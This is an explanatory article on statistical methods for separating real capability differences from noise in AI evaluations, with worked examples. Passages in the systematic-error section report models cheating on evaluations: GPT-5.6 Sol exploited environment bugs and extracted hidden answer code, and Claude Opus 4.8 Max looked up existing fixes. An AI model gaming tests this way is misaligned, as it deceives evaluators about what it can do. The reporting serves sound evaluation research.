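# Statistical criteria for telling real capability differences from noise in AI evaluations

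## What an evaluation score contains: capability, chance and bias

An AI evaluation is a fixed procedure that gives an AI system tasks and turns its answers into a score. Developers use the scores to choose between versions of a model, and buyers use them to choose between products. Developers and government institutes also use them to judge whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. Most of these uses involve comparing models. When one model scores higher than another, the gap may reflect a real difference in capability, but it may also be due to luck or a fault in the test. Statisticians have criteria for telling these apart. The best known are significance tests, which are based on how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Laboratories that screen chemicals for new drugs also use criteria for checking the test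 itself, by running it on samples whose correct result they already know.

### Items, runs and scores

The smallest unit of an evaluation is the item, a single question or task with a rule for judging the answer. An item may be a multiple-choice chemistry question or a fault in a computer program that the model has to repair. A grader judges each answer. The grader can be a person, but more often it is a short program that compares the answer with a key or runs tests on the repaired code, or a second language model that follows a marking scheme. A run is one complete pass of a model through all the items, and the score is usually the share of items the model got right. Many people call an evaluation that several groups share a "benchmark". NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of public bodies that study AI measurement, uses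 "testing run" more broadly, to mean a whole set of evaluations.

Many current evaluations test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Software called a harness or scaffold passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. An agent's score therefore measures the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

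A score is evidence of a capability, such as mathematical reasoning, that is too abstract for anyone to measure directly. NAAIMES calls such a concept a "measurement construct". To produce a score for it, someone has to choose items, write instructions and set marking rules, and any of these can go wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking item on which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy and got the customer a better result than the item's designers had foreseen, but the grader marked it as a failure.

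A score also depends on how the evaluator summarizes repeated attempts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model DeepSWE-preview ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. On a single attempt, it solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. All three figures correctly summarize the same ten runs. A programmer who can check the results and try again cares about the 52.9%, while a company that lets the agent work unsupervised cares about the 15.5%.

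### Random error

Random error changes from one repetition of an evaluation to the next, in no fixed direction. Some of it comes from the choice of questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a post that presents Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), treats an evaluation's questions as a draw from a much larger "question universe", so a model may score well partly because the questions drawn happen to suit it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy across all similar questions. Error from the choice of questions affects only claims about the second, but those are the claims most people want to make. Two models that differ clearly on the benchmark may not differ clearly across the larger population of questions.

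A model's answers also vary between runs, because a language model draws each next word, or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities. The same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, harness and settings ten times each, and the best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the "temperature" to zero, which in theory makes the model always pick the most likely word, did not remove the spread, because rounding and the way servers batch requests still introduce small differences. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the agent then pursued a different solution.

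A model's score on a single task can vary greatly between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), an evaluation of agents that operate business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one task in one run and 0.10 in another. Much of this noise comes from items near the limit of what a model can do. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one configuration of a coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed the formal checks every time on 15 cases, failed every time on one, and had mixed results on the other 16.

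The grader also adds noise, since a language model acting as judge may pass an answer once and fail the same answer the next time. In the *AgentLens* data, inconsistent grading mattered less than inconsistent work by the agent. The formal checks on whether the agent had finished the task accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the overall score.

Repetition reduces these chance errors because errors in both directions tend to cancel in an average. Running the model again on the same items averages out the randomness in its sampled answers, but only new items average out chance differences in which items were selected.

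### Standard deviation and standard error

Two measures of spread describe random error, and people confuse them often enough that medical editors still argue over which one to print. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, gives the distinction: the standard deviation describes how dispersed the data are, and the standard error describes how precisely the data fix the mean. For n measurements x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄, the formulas are

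standard deviation: s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]

standard error of the mean: s / √n

where the second formula assumes that the measurements are independent.

Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% over ten runs with a simple harness. Individual runs fell between 28.8% and 32.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The standard error of the ten-run average is therefore 1.0/√10, or about 0.3 points. Ninety more runs would reduce the standard error to 0.1 points, but the standard deviation would stay near 1.0 because it measures how much individual runs vary, which doesn't depend on the number of runs.

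Here each measurement was a whole run, but it can also be a single item, scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The standard deviation is then √[p(1 − p)], where p is the share of right answers. For p = 0.314 it is 0.46. Dividing by √500 gives a standard error of 2.1 points for one run, if the 500 tasks are independent draws from a larger pool. This is about twice the 1.0 point seen between repeat runs, because those runs all used the same 500 tasks. The 2.1 points combine about 1.0 from the sampled answers and about 1.8 from the choice of tasks (the squares add up, not the figures themselves). Averaging ten runs shrinks the first part to 0.3 but leaves the second unchanged. Reporting only the spread between repeat runs therefore makes estimates of the model's general ability look far more certain than they are.

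Evaluators usually turn a standard error into a 95% confidence interval, which runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If they repeated the whole process many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, provided that the only error is random.

### Systematic error

Systematic error, or bias, shifts every repetition in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. If a kitchen scale reads 50 grams too high, the average of a hundred weighings will be very precise but still 50 grams too high.

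The prompt is a common source of bias. A prompt that suits one model may confuse another, and a low score is then weak evidence of what the second model could do. The tested model may also be degraded. NAAIMES warns that some providers serve a model at reduced numerical precision to save computing power, and that faulty templates can garble its input. It notes that such changes are hard to spot in the overall score. The set of test items can also change. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. If the missing 23 were harder than the rest, the scores came out too high.

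Computing resources also measurably affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. It used the same harness throughout and varied only how strictly the system enforced limits on memory and processing. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest enforcement. The gaps between leading models on public rankings are often smaller than that.

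It is hard to say which score in this experiment was the right one, because generous resource limits made it a different test. Under strict limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, against 0.5% with no limits. Tripling the allowance removed most of these errors but barely changed the score, since the agent would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 percentage points while the error rate fell by only 1.6. The agent could now install large software packages and run memory-intensive tests, which let it solve additional tasks. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic concludes that gaps below 3 points on agentic coding evaluations deserve scepticism until the configurations are documented and matched, though it has rigorously tested only its own models.

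Leaked answers inflate some models' scores more than others. Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5, examined runs on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 Max solved, it had looked up the existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor sealed the project histories and restricted internet access, Opus fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer from 74.7% to 54.0%. The gap between them grew from 12.4 points to 19.0, so the shared fault had not cancelled out in the comparison. These are a vendor's own measurements, and some of the drop may come from the loss of legitimate help such as online documentation. Separately, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates, based on an audit, that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

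METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR reports a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a human, not how long the model can keep running, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task forbade, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon therefore depended on how METR scored those attempts.

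| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The first interval ends at 40 hours, and both of the other estimates lie outside it. A confidence interval covers the random error under one scoring rule, but not the uncertainty about which rule to use. None of the three rules looks safe. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have done some of those tasks honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it never did. Discarding the attempts avoids both mistakes but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which makes the interval extremely wide. METR called none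 of the figures robust. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

Averaging repeated runs reduces only the errors that vary between them, so whether an error acts as bias or as random error can depend on how the evaluation is run. Anthropic's engineers noticed, without measuring it formally, that pass rates drift with the time of day, probably because of server traffic. This drift biases the score if an evaluator does every run in one afternoon, but spreading the runs over several days turns much of it into random error, which averaging can reduce. Testing many wordings of a prompt instead of one would do the same for errors caused by wording.

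### Controls

Experimenters use controls to catch errors that repeating a test does not remove. A home pregnancy test, for example, reacts to a hormone in urine. To check a batch, the maker can dip one strip in a sample known to contain the hormone and another in a sample known to lack it. The first sample is the positive control, a case known to have the property, which a working test must score high. The second is the negative control, a case known to lack the property, which a working test must score low. If a line appears for both samples, a line is not evidence of the hormone, and a customer would learn nothing more by using ten strips from that batch.

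In an AI evaluation, the natural positive control is a model that has the capability, and the natural negative control is a model that lacks it. Individual tasks can have controls too. Anthropic advises test builders to write a reference solution known to work for each task and confirm that every grader passes it. An answer that clearly does not solve the task can serve as the negative control, and the grader should fail it.

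### Two models and 200 questions

Suppose that models A and B each make one run through the same evaluation of 200 questions, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 130 | 10 | 140 |
| A wrong | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Model A answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, or 70%, and model B answers 160, or 80%. The standard deviation of A's item scores is √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.46, which gives its score a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. For B, the figures are 0.40 and 2.8 percentage points. The models were both right or both wrong on 160 questions, so the gap of ten percentage points comes from the other 40, where only B was right on 30 and only A was right on 10.

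Chance could account for some or all of that gap. But if B's training data had included the 30 questions that only B got right, B would beat A every time the test was repeated, by a margin too large to attribute to chance, and the result would still not be evidence that B is more capable. We therefore need to ask both whether the gap between A and B is more than chance and whether the test can separate a model that has the capability from one that lacks it, since answering one question does not settle the other.

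## Testing whether two scores differ by more than chance

Model B beat model A by ten points on the same 200 questions. To judge whether luck could explain the gap, an evaluator assumes the two models are equally able (the null hypothesis) and calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least this large. That frequency is the p-value. By convention, a gap is "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. Because the calculation assumes the models are equally able, the p-value is not the probability that they are, though people often misread it that way.

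The calculation requires the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The right formula depends on whether both models answered the same questions. Miller set out these formulas for language models in 2024, but they have long been standard in other sciences.

### Separate questions

Suppose first that A and B had each answered a different set of 200 questions from the same pool. A hard draw for A would then have no bearing on B's draw. The two errors are independent, so their squares add:

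SE(B − A) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

With standard errors of 3.2 and 2.8 points for the two scores, the standard error of the gap is 4.3 points. The z-score is the gap divided by its standard error, which is 10/4.3, or about 2.3. If the models were equal, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. A z-score of 2.3 corresponds to p = 0.02, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 1.6 to 18.4 points. The interval excludes zero exactly when z is outside ±1.96, so it leads to the same conclusion as the test and also shows which gaps are compatible with the data.

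Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. A's interval runs from 64% to 76% and B's from 74% to 86%, yet the test on the difference is significant. A common mistake is to compare the intervals instead, which might lead a reader to conclude that the models are indistinguishable.

### Shared questions

In fact both models answered the same questions, and Miller advises evaluators to use this by working with the difference on each question. Subtracting A's score from B's gives +1 on 30 questions, −1 on 10 and 0 on the other 160. The mean difference is 0.10 and the mean of the squared differences is 40/200, or 0.20. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) is therefore 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19, and

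SE(B − A) = √(0.19/200) = 3.1 points.

Now z is about 3.2 and p about 0.001, and the confidence interval narrows to between 4 and 16 points.

The gain comes from the correlation between the models' answers. The variance of a difference is

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance, for right-or-wrong answers, is the share of questions both models got right minus the share they would both get right if their successes were unrelated. Unrelated successes would coincide on 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the questions, or 112. The models were in fact both right on 130, or 65%, so the covariance is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21 + 0.16 − 0.18 = 0.19. The correlation is about 0.49. Both models find the easy questions easy, and that shared difficulty drops out when one score is subtracted from the other. Without pairing, each model would need about 390 questions to reach the same precision.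 If the correlation were zero, pairing would gain nothing.

Pairing requires question-level results, which many developers do not publish. Miller asks them to report at least the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' question scores, because a reader who has only the headline scores must use the unpaired figure of 4.3 points.

The sign test checks the result using only the 40 questions on which the models disagree. If the models were equal, each would be equally likely to get any one of these questions right, and a split of 30 to 10 or more uneven, in either direction, would have a probability of 0.002. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that this test gives nearly the same answer as the paired standard error and the bootstrap, which redraws the questions at random many times and recalculates the gap each time.

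### Questions that come in groups

All of this assumes that the questions are independent draws. Many evaluations break the assumption by asking several questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get all of its questions wrong, so ten questions on one passage carry less information than ten on separate ones. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. With dᵢ for the difference on question i and d̄ for the average difference, it is

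SE = (1/n) √[ Σ over groups ( Σ within group (dᵢ − d̄) )² ].

The formula adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them. Deviations in the same direction therefore raise the standard error, while unrelated ones mostly cancel. For single scores of Anthropic's models, the adjustment raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

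Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the damage directly by repeatedly drawing 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template has many variants with different numbers. The ordinary 95% interval kept almost the same width throughout, while the real spread of the scores more than tripled:

| How the 100 problems were chosen | Standard deviation of the score | How often the 95% interval held the true value |
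|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.2 points | 51% |

A standard rule from survey research predicts much of this. With m questions per group and a correlation of ρ between questions in the same group, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, a factor called the design effect. If the 200 questions in the running example came from 40 passages with five questions each, and the differences within a passage had a correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 1.8. The standard error would rise from 3.1 to 4.1 points, and z would fall to 2.4. At a correlation above about 0.43, the gap would no longer be significant.

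Clustered methods fail when there are few groups. Resampling whole templates gave intervals that contained the true value 85% of the time with ten templates, and the method cannot be used with a single group. Qiu instead estimates ρ from other questions or from earlier models' results and widens the interval to match. This restored coverage to 93–98% for single-attempt scores, but worked less well when the score was the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts. Grouping mattered much less on SWE-bench Verified, where taking 40 tasks from two code repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

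### The smallest difference a test can detect

A test can also miss a difference that is real. Its power is the probability that it will detect a true difference of a given size. In the running example, B has to lead by 1.96 × 3.1, or about 6 points, for the result to be significant. If B's true lead were exactly 6 points, chance would push the observed lead below that line half the time, so the power would be only 50%. To raise it to 80%, the true lead has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the line, because a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors short of the truth 20% of the time. The minimum detectable difference is therefore

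(1.96 + 0.84) × 3.08 = 8.6 points.

With separate questions for each model it would be 12 points. Most of the gaps that developers advertise are smaller than either figure.

Low power also means that someone who reads only the significant results will tend to overestimate the difference. If B's true lead were 4 points, about a quarter of such tests would find a significant difference, and all of those would show a lead of 6 points or more.

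The formula can be turned round to give the number of questions needed:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(B − A) / (difference)²

At the running example's variance of 0.19, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,660 questions, and a 1-point difference takes about 15,000. Miller's example needs only 969 questions for 3 points, because Miller assumes that the evaluator can read the probability a model assigns to the right answer and so avoid the randomness of sampled answers. That is possible with some multiple-choice tests, but not when the model reasons at length before answering.

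### Data noise and prediction noise

When more questions are not available, an evaluator can ask each question several times, which reduces only the noise in the model's answers. Wang calls this "prediction noise", and the noise from the selection of questions "data noise". Their variances add up to the total. If each model answers each question K times, Miller's formula for the paired standard error becomes

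SE(B − A) = √[ (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n ],

where ω² is the data variance of the difference and σ_A² and σ_B² are the prediction variances of the two models. Repetition reduces only the last two terms. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.5. Unlimited repetition would still leave it at 6.6.

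Miller assumed the sizes of these terms for illustration, while Wang measured them by calculating the noise in the score difference between every pair of models with question-level results on an evaluation. This "all-pairs" analysis covers more than 100,000 pairs across many evaluations. For MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, Wang used about 1,000 answers to each question from each model.

The total noise is easy to predict for models of similar ability, because the paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of either model. The paired standard error of the difference is then about the same as the standard error of a single score. In the running example, the single scores have standard errors of 3.2 and 2.8 points, and the paired difference has a standard error of 3.1 points. Models that score close to chance on multiple-choice tests are an exception, because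 their answers are less correlated.

Wang also found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. This may seem to contradict the figures for DeepSWE-preview, where the choice of tasks added more error than the sampled answers did, but those concerned the score of one model. In a difference between two models, most of the effect of easy and hard questions cancels, while each model's sampling luck remains. Averaging repeated answers therefore helps most when the comparison is already paired, as Wang's figures for typical pairs of models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, show:

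| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Another of Wang's examples uses SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. A paired comparison with one answer per task gave a z-score of 1.7, which is not significant. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) raised the z-score to 3.5.

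On MATH500, the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. If the data part were exactly half the prediction part in the running example, ten answers per question would cut the standard error from 3.1 to 1.6 points and the minimum detectable difference from 8.6 to 4.6. Separating the two kinds of noise requires at least two answers to the same question, so the example's single run of each model isn't enough to check that ratio.

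Miller advises against lowering the temperature as a shortcut for removing prediction noise. At temperature zero, a model always gives its more likely answer, so a true-or-false question it would otherwise get right 60% of the time counts as fully solved, and one it would get right 40% of the time counts as fully failed. This turns variation between answers to the same question into variation between questions, which averaging repeated answers can't reduce. Wang's measurements on the coding test CRUXEval are consistent with this explanation, since prediction noise was the larger part at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

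Wang's analysis uses only data from tests that mark answers right or wrong, and it does not correct for grouped questions. Averaging also measures only one sense of "better". If one model is right 60% of the time on every question and another is right 90% of the time, their average accuracies differ greatly, but both would approach 100% if they answered each question many times and submitted the most common answer. With enough repetition, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so evaluators also need to measure effect size.

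### A fixed benchmark and the wider population

NIST's report AI 800-3 distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the test's own questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all questions similar to those in the test. The same average can estimate both, but it has a different standard error for each because data noise matters only for generalized accuracy.

The usual standard error, s/√n, includes both kinds of noise. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, explains that the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's confidence intervals for being too narrow, since they cover only the spread between repeated runs. In Wang's view, the fixed set of questions is seldom what matters. Exceptions would include a driving theory test whose questions are public and a list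 of important unsolved problems.

NIST recommends considering a third method, the generalized linear mixed model. It treats the chance of a correct answer as depending on the AI system's ability and the question's difficulty, and estimates both from all the results together. NIST tried it on 22 AI models and three benchmarks and obtained similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on additional assumptions about the data, though NIST notes that the method offers some ways to check them.

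The fitted model can also be used to decide whether to add new questions or collect repeated answers to existing ones. A group of AI models scored about 83% on average on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard: "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. The models answered each penguin question more consistently than each Formal Fallacies question, but their scores varied more from one penguin question to another. New questions would therefore help relatively more on the penguin task, while repeated answers would help relatively more on Formal Fallacies.

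### Small tests

The 1.96 in these formulas comes from the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent measurements is approximately normally distributed. The approximation can be poor when there are few measurements. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how poor it is by simulating results from known accuracies. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of results from each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy.

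At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. The interval can also be absurd. If a model answers all of 20 questions correctly, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The bootstrap did no better, because it only resamples the observed answers.

For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval as a replacement. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy p from which the observed score lies less than 1.96 standard errors away, with the standard error calculated from p rather than from the score. It therefore keeps a sensible width at scores of 0% and 100%. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. After S right answers to N questions, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S),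 and the interval is its middle 95%. Exact methods, such as the Clopper-Pearson interval for one score and Fisher's exact test for two, guarantee at least the stated coverage but tend to be wider or stricter than necessary.

In simulations of small tests with grouped or paired questions, only Bayesian methods came close to the stated coverage. The main experiments favored them by drawing the true accuracies from the same distribution that the Bayesian method used as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues made the two distributions differ, Bayesian coverage generally remained at least as good as the usual method's. They set no minimum number of questions, but argue that evaluators have little reason to keep the usual method for small tests, because the alternatives are easy to use and do no worse on large ones.

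#### Ten attempts at a simulated network attack

Tests of dangerous capabilities often include few attempts, because each attempt is long and expensive. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

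Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, which is too few attempts to establish a clear lead. The Wilson intervals overlap widely, running from 31% to 83% for Mythos and from 11% to 60% for GPT-5.5. Fisher's exact test applies because the 20 attempts were separate, with no shared questions to pair. If the models were equally able, any 10 of the 20 attempts would be equally likely to be the Mythos attempts. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 attempts from 20, and 34,166 of them (18.5%) include at least six of the nine successes. A lead at least as large for GPT-5.5 is equally likely, so the chance of a gap this large in either direction is 37% (p = 0.37).

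Against 3 successes for GPT-5.5, Mythos would have needed 9 of 10 to reach significance. If the true rates were 60% and 30%, a test with 80% power would take about 40 attempts per model. A high p-value also does not show that the models are equal. The Bayesian comparison that Bowyer and colleagues recommend gives a probability of about 90% that Mythos has the higher success rate, which is a reasonable summary of so little evidence. AISI does not rank the models based on the two counts. In an earlier AISI test, which The Decoder reported, GPT-5.5 finished the same range in 2 of 10 attempts, and the change to 3 is too small to show progress.

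The Mythos checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. If an earlier model had failed all ten of its attempts, Fisher's test would give p = 0.21, so the counts would not establish that the new model succeeds more often. They do establish that it can complete the range, since one genuine success is enough when nobody passes the task by luck. Wang similarly argues that if a model solved an important open problem, no one would object that the sample size was one.

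#### No success in ten attempts

Failures give much weaker evidence of inability. A model with a success rate of p fails ten independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. This probability is 0.05 when p = 0.26, so ten straight failures are compatible, at the one-sided 95% level, with a success rate as high as 26%. An attacker whose model succeeded at that rate would need about four tries on average. Ruling out a rate above 5% at the same level requires 59 straight failures, and ruling out a rate above 1% requires 299.

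Even these limits, including the one of 26%, account only for chance and hold only under the conditions of the test. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt on its ranges, and thought that results would probably still improve with more. The ranges had no active defences, and adding them would lower the results.

### The best of many

The 5% error rate of a significance test applies to one comparison. If an evaluator makes 20 independent comparisons between equally able models, the probability that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This multiple comparisons problem arises whenever someone tests many models, checkpoints, prompts or benchmarks and then highlights the most striking result.

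The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With a threshold of 0.05 and 20 comparisons, each p-value has to be below 0.0025. The correction works whether or not the comparisons are independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. In the running example, the sign test's p-value of 0.0022 would remain significant after correcting for up to 22 comparisons, while the unpaired p-value of 0.02 would remain significant for at most two.

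Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary when the comparisons overlap. Dunnett's test is designed for comparing several models with the same baseline model, and it accounts for the resulting correlation. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/m, and declares that one and all before it significant. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of how web search and mode of access affect models' answers, applied the procedure to its primary tests and reported raw p-values for its exploratory ones. This is fair if the researchers decide which tests are exploratory before they see the results. Otherwise they can weaken the correction by relabeling primary tests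 as exploratory.

Selection also inflates the winning score. For example, ten checkpoints might all score 70% in the long run. Each would have a standard error of 3.2 points on the 200 questions, and if their results had a correlation of 0.5, the best of the ten would score about 73.5% on average. The extra 3.5 points are luck, and most of them would vanish on a new set of questions. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the value most.

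Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much the winner's curse inflates the top score on public rankings. They repeatedly draw a smaller set of tasks from a benchmark, rank the models on it, and measure how far the winner's score on that set exceeds its score on the whole benchmark. They then rescale this excess to the full number of tasks to estimate the inflation. On a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with 173 entries, the two leaders were tied at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Each leader kept first place in only about 30% of the redraws, and the method put 13 models in the top group.

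Scoring the winner on fresh questions removes this inflation, but keeping the benchmark private does not, because the inflation comes from sampling noise and not from leaked questions. An evaluator can choose the winner on one half of the tasks and score it on the other half, though this makes the test smaller. Xu and colleagues used such splits to check their correction on 14 benchmarks, and found that the correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7.

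All these corrections require knowing how many models were tested, which outsiders often don't. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite evidence that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public ranking platform before one release and published the best. Variants of one model make similar mistakes, so 27 of them offer fewer chances of a lucky score than 27 unrelated models. Yang and Chen calculate that they could be equivalent to anywhere from 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on how closely their scores are correlated. Since outsiders don't know the number of variants or the correlation, they calculate how many hidden variants it would take, at each level of correlation, for chance to explain a published lead.

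One analysis examined 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that one model beats the model ranked just below it. For 391 of them, the lead was too small to be significant even if the developer had tested only one model. One of the other three claims, for the third-place model, was no longer supported when the analysis assumed three or more hidden variants, meaning models the developer tested but did not disclose.

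## Measuring how large a difference is

Whether a gap is significant depends on both its size and the number of questions. B's ten-point lead has a z-score of 3.2 on 200 questions, but the same lead would have a z-score of 1.0 on 20 questions and 10.3 on 2,000. If the spread of the differences stayed the same, a lead of 1 point would become significant at about 7,300 questions, and a lead of 0.1 points at about 730,000. With enough questions, any nonzero true gap becomes significant, so a tiny p-value may only reflect the number of questions.

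An effect size measures how large a difference is. Adding questions makes the estimate more precise but does not steadily increase it the way it increases z.

### Points, odds and standard deviations

B's lead of ten percentage points is itself an effect size, and usually the easiest one to interpret, because it means ten more right answers per hundred questions. But the share of errors that a ten-point gain removes depends on the starting score. A rise from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of the errors, while a rise from 89% to 99% removes about nine-tenths of them.

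The odds ratio takes this into account. A model's odds are its right answers divided by its wrong ones, which gives 140/60 = 2.33 for A and 160/40 = 4 for B, so the odds ratio is 1.71. The rise from 50% to 60% has an odds ratio of 1.5, and the rise from 89% to 99% has one of 12. Because A and B answered the same questions, an evaluator can also calculate a paired odds ratio from the questions that only one of them got right, which is 30/10 = 3. It estimates how much better B's odds are on the same question, whereas 1.71 compares the overall scores. Both figures are correct, so evaluators have to state which one they are reporting.

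Standardized effect sizes divide the difference by a standard deviation, which lets researchers compare results from tests with different scales. The best known is Cohen's d. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the formula for two separate groups, which for groups of equal size is

d = (x̄_B − x̄_A) / √[(s_A² + s_B²)/2].

Cohen's h is designed for proportions:

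h = 2 arcsin √p_B − 2 arcsin √p_A.

The arcsine stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores vary less by chance. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a study of whether language models can control their internal states, uses d for measurements taken inside the models and h for the proportions of their self-reports. It gives the standard error of h as √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), which depends only on the sample sizes. For two models with 200 separate questions each, the standard error is 0.10. An h of 0.23 would then have a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.43.

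For paired data there is also d_z, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. All three standardized measures happen to agree for A and B:

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | 80 − 70 | 10 points |
| Odds ratio | (160/40) / (140/60) | 1.71 |
| Cohen's d | 0.10 / 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Cohen's h | 2 arcsin √0.8 − 2 arcsin √0.7 | 0.23 |
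| Paired d_z | 0.10 / 0.44 | 0.23 |

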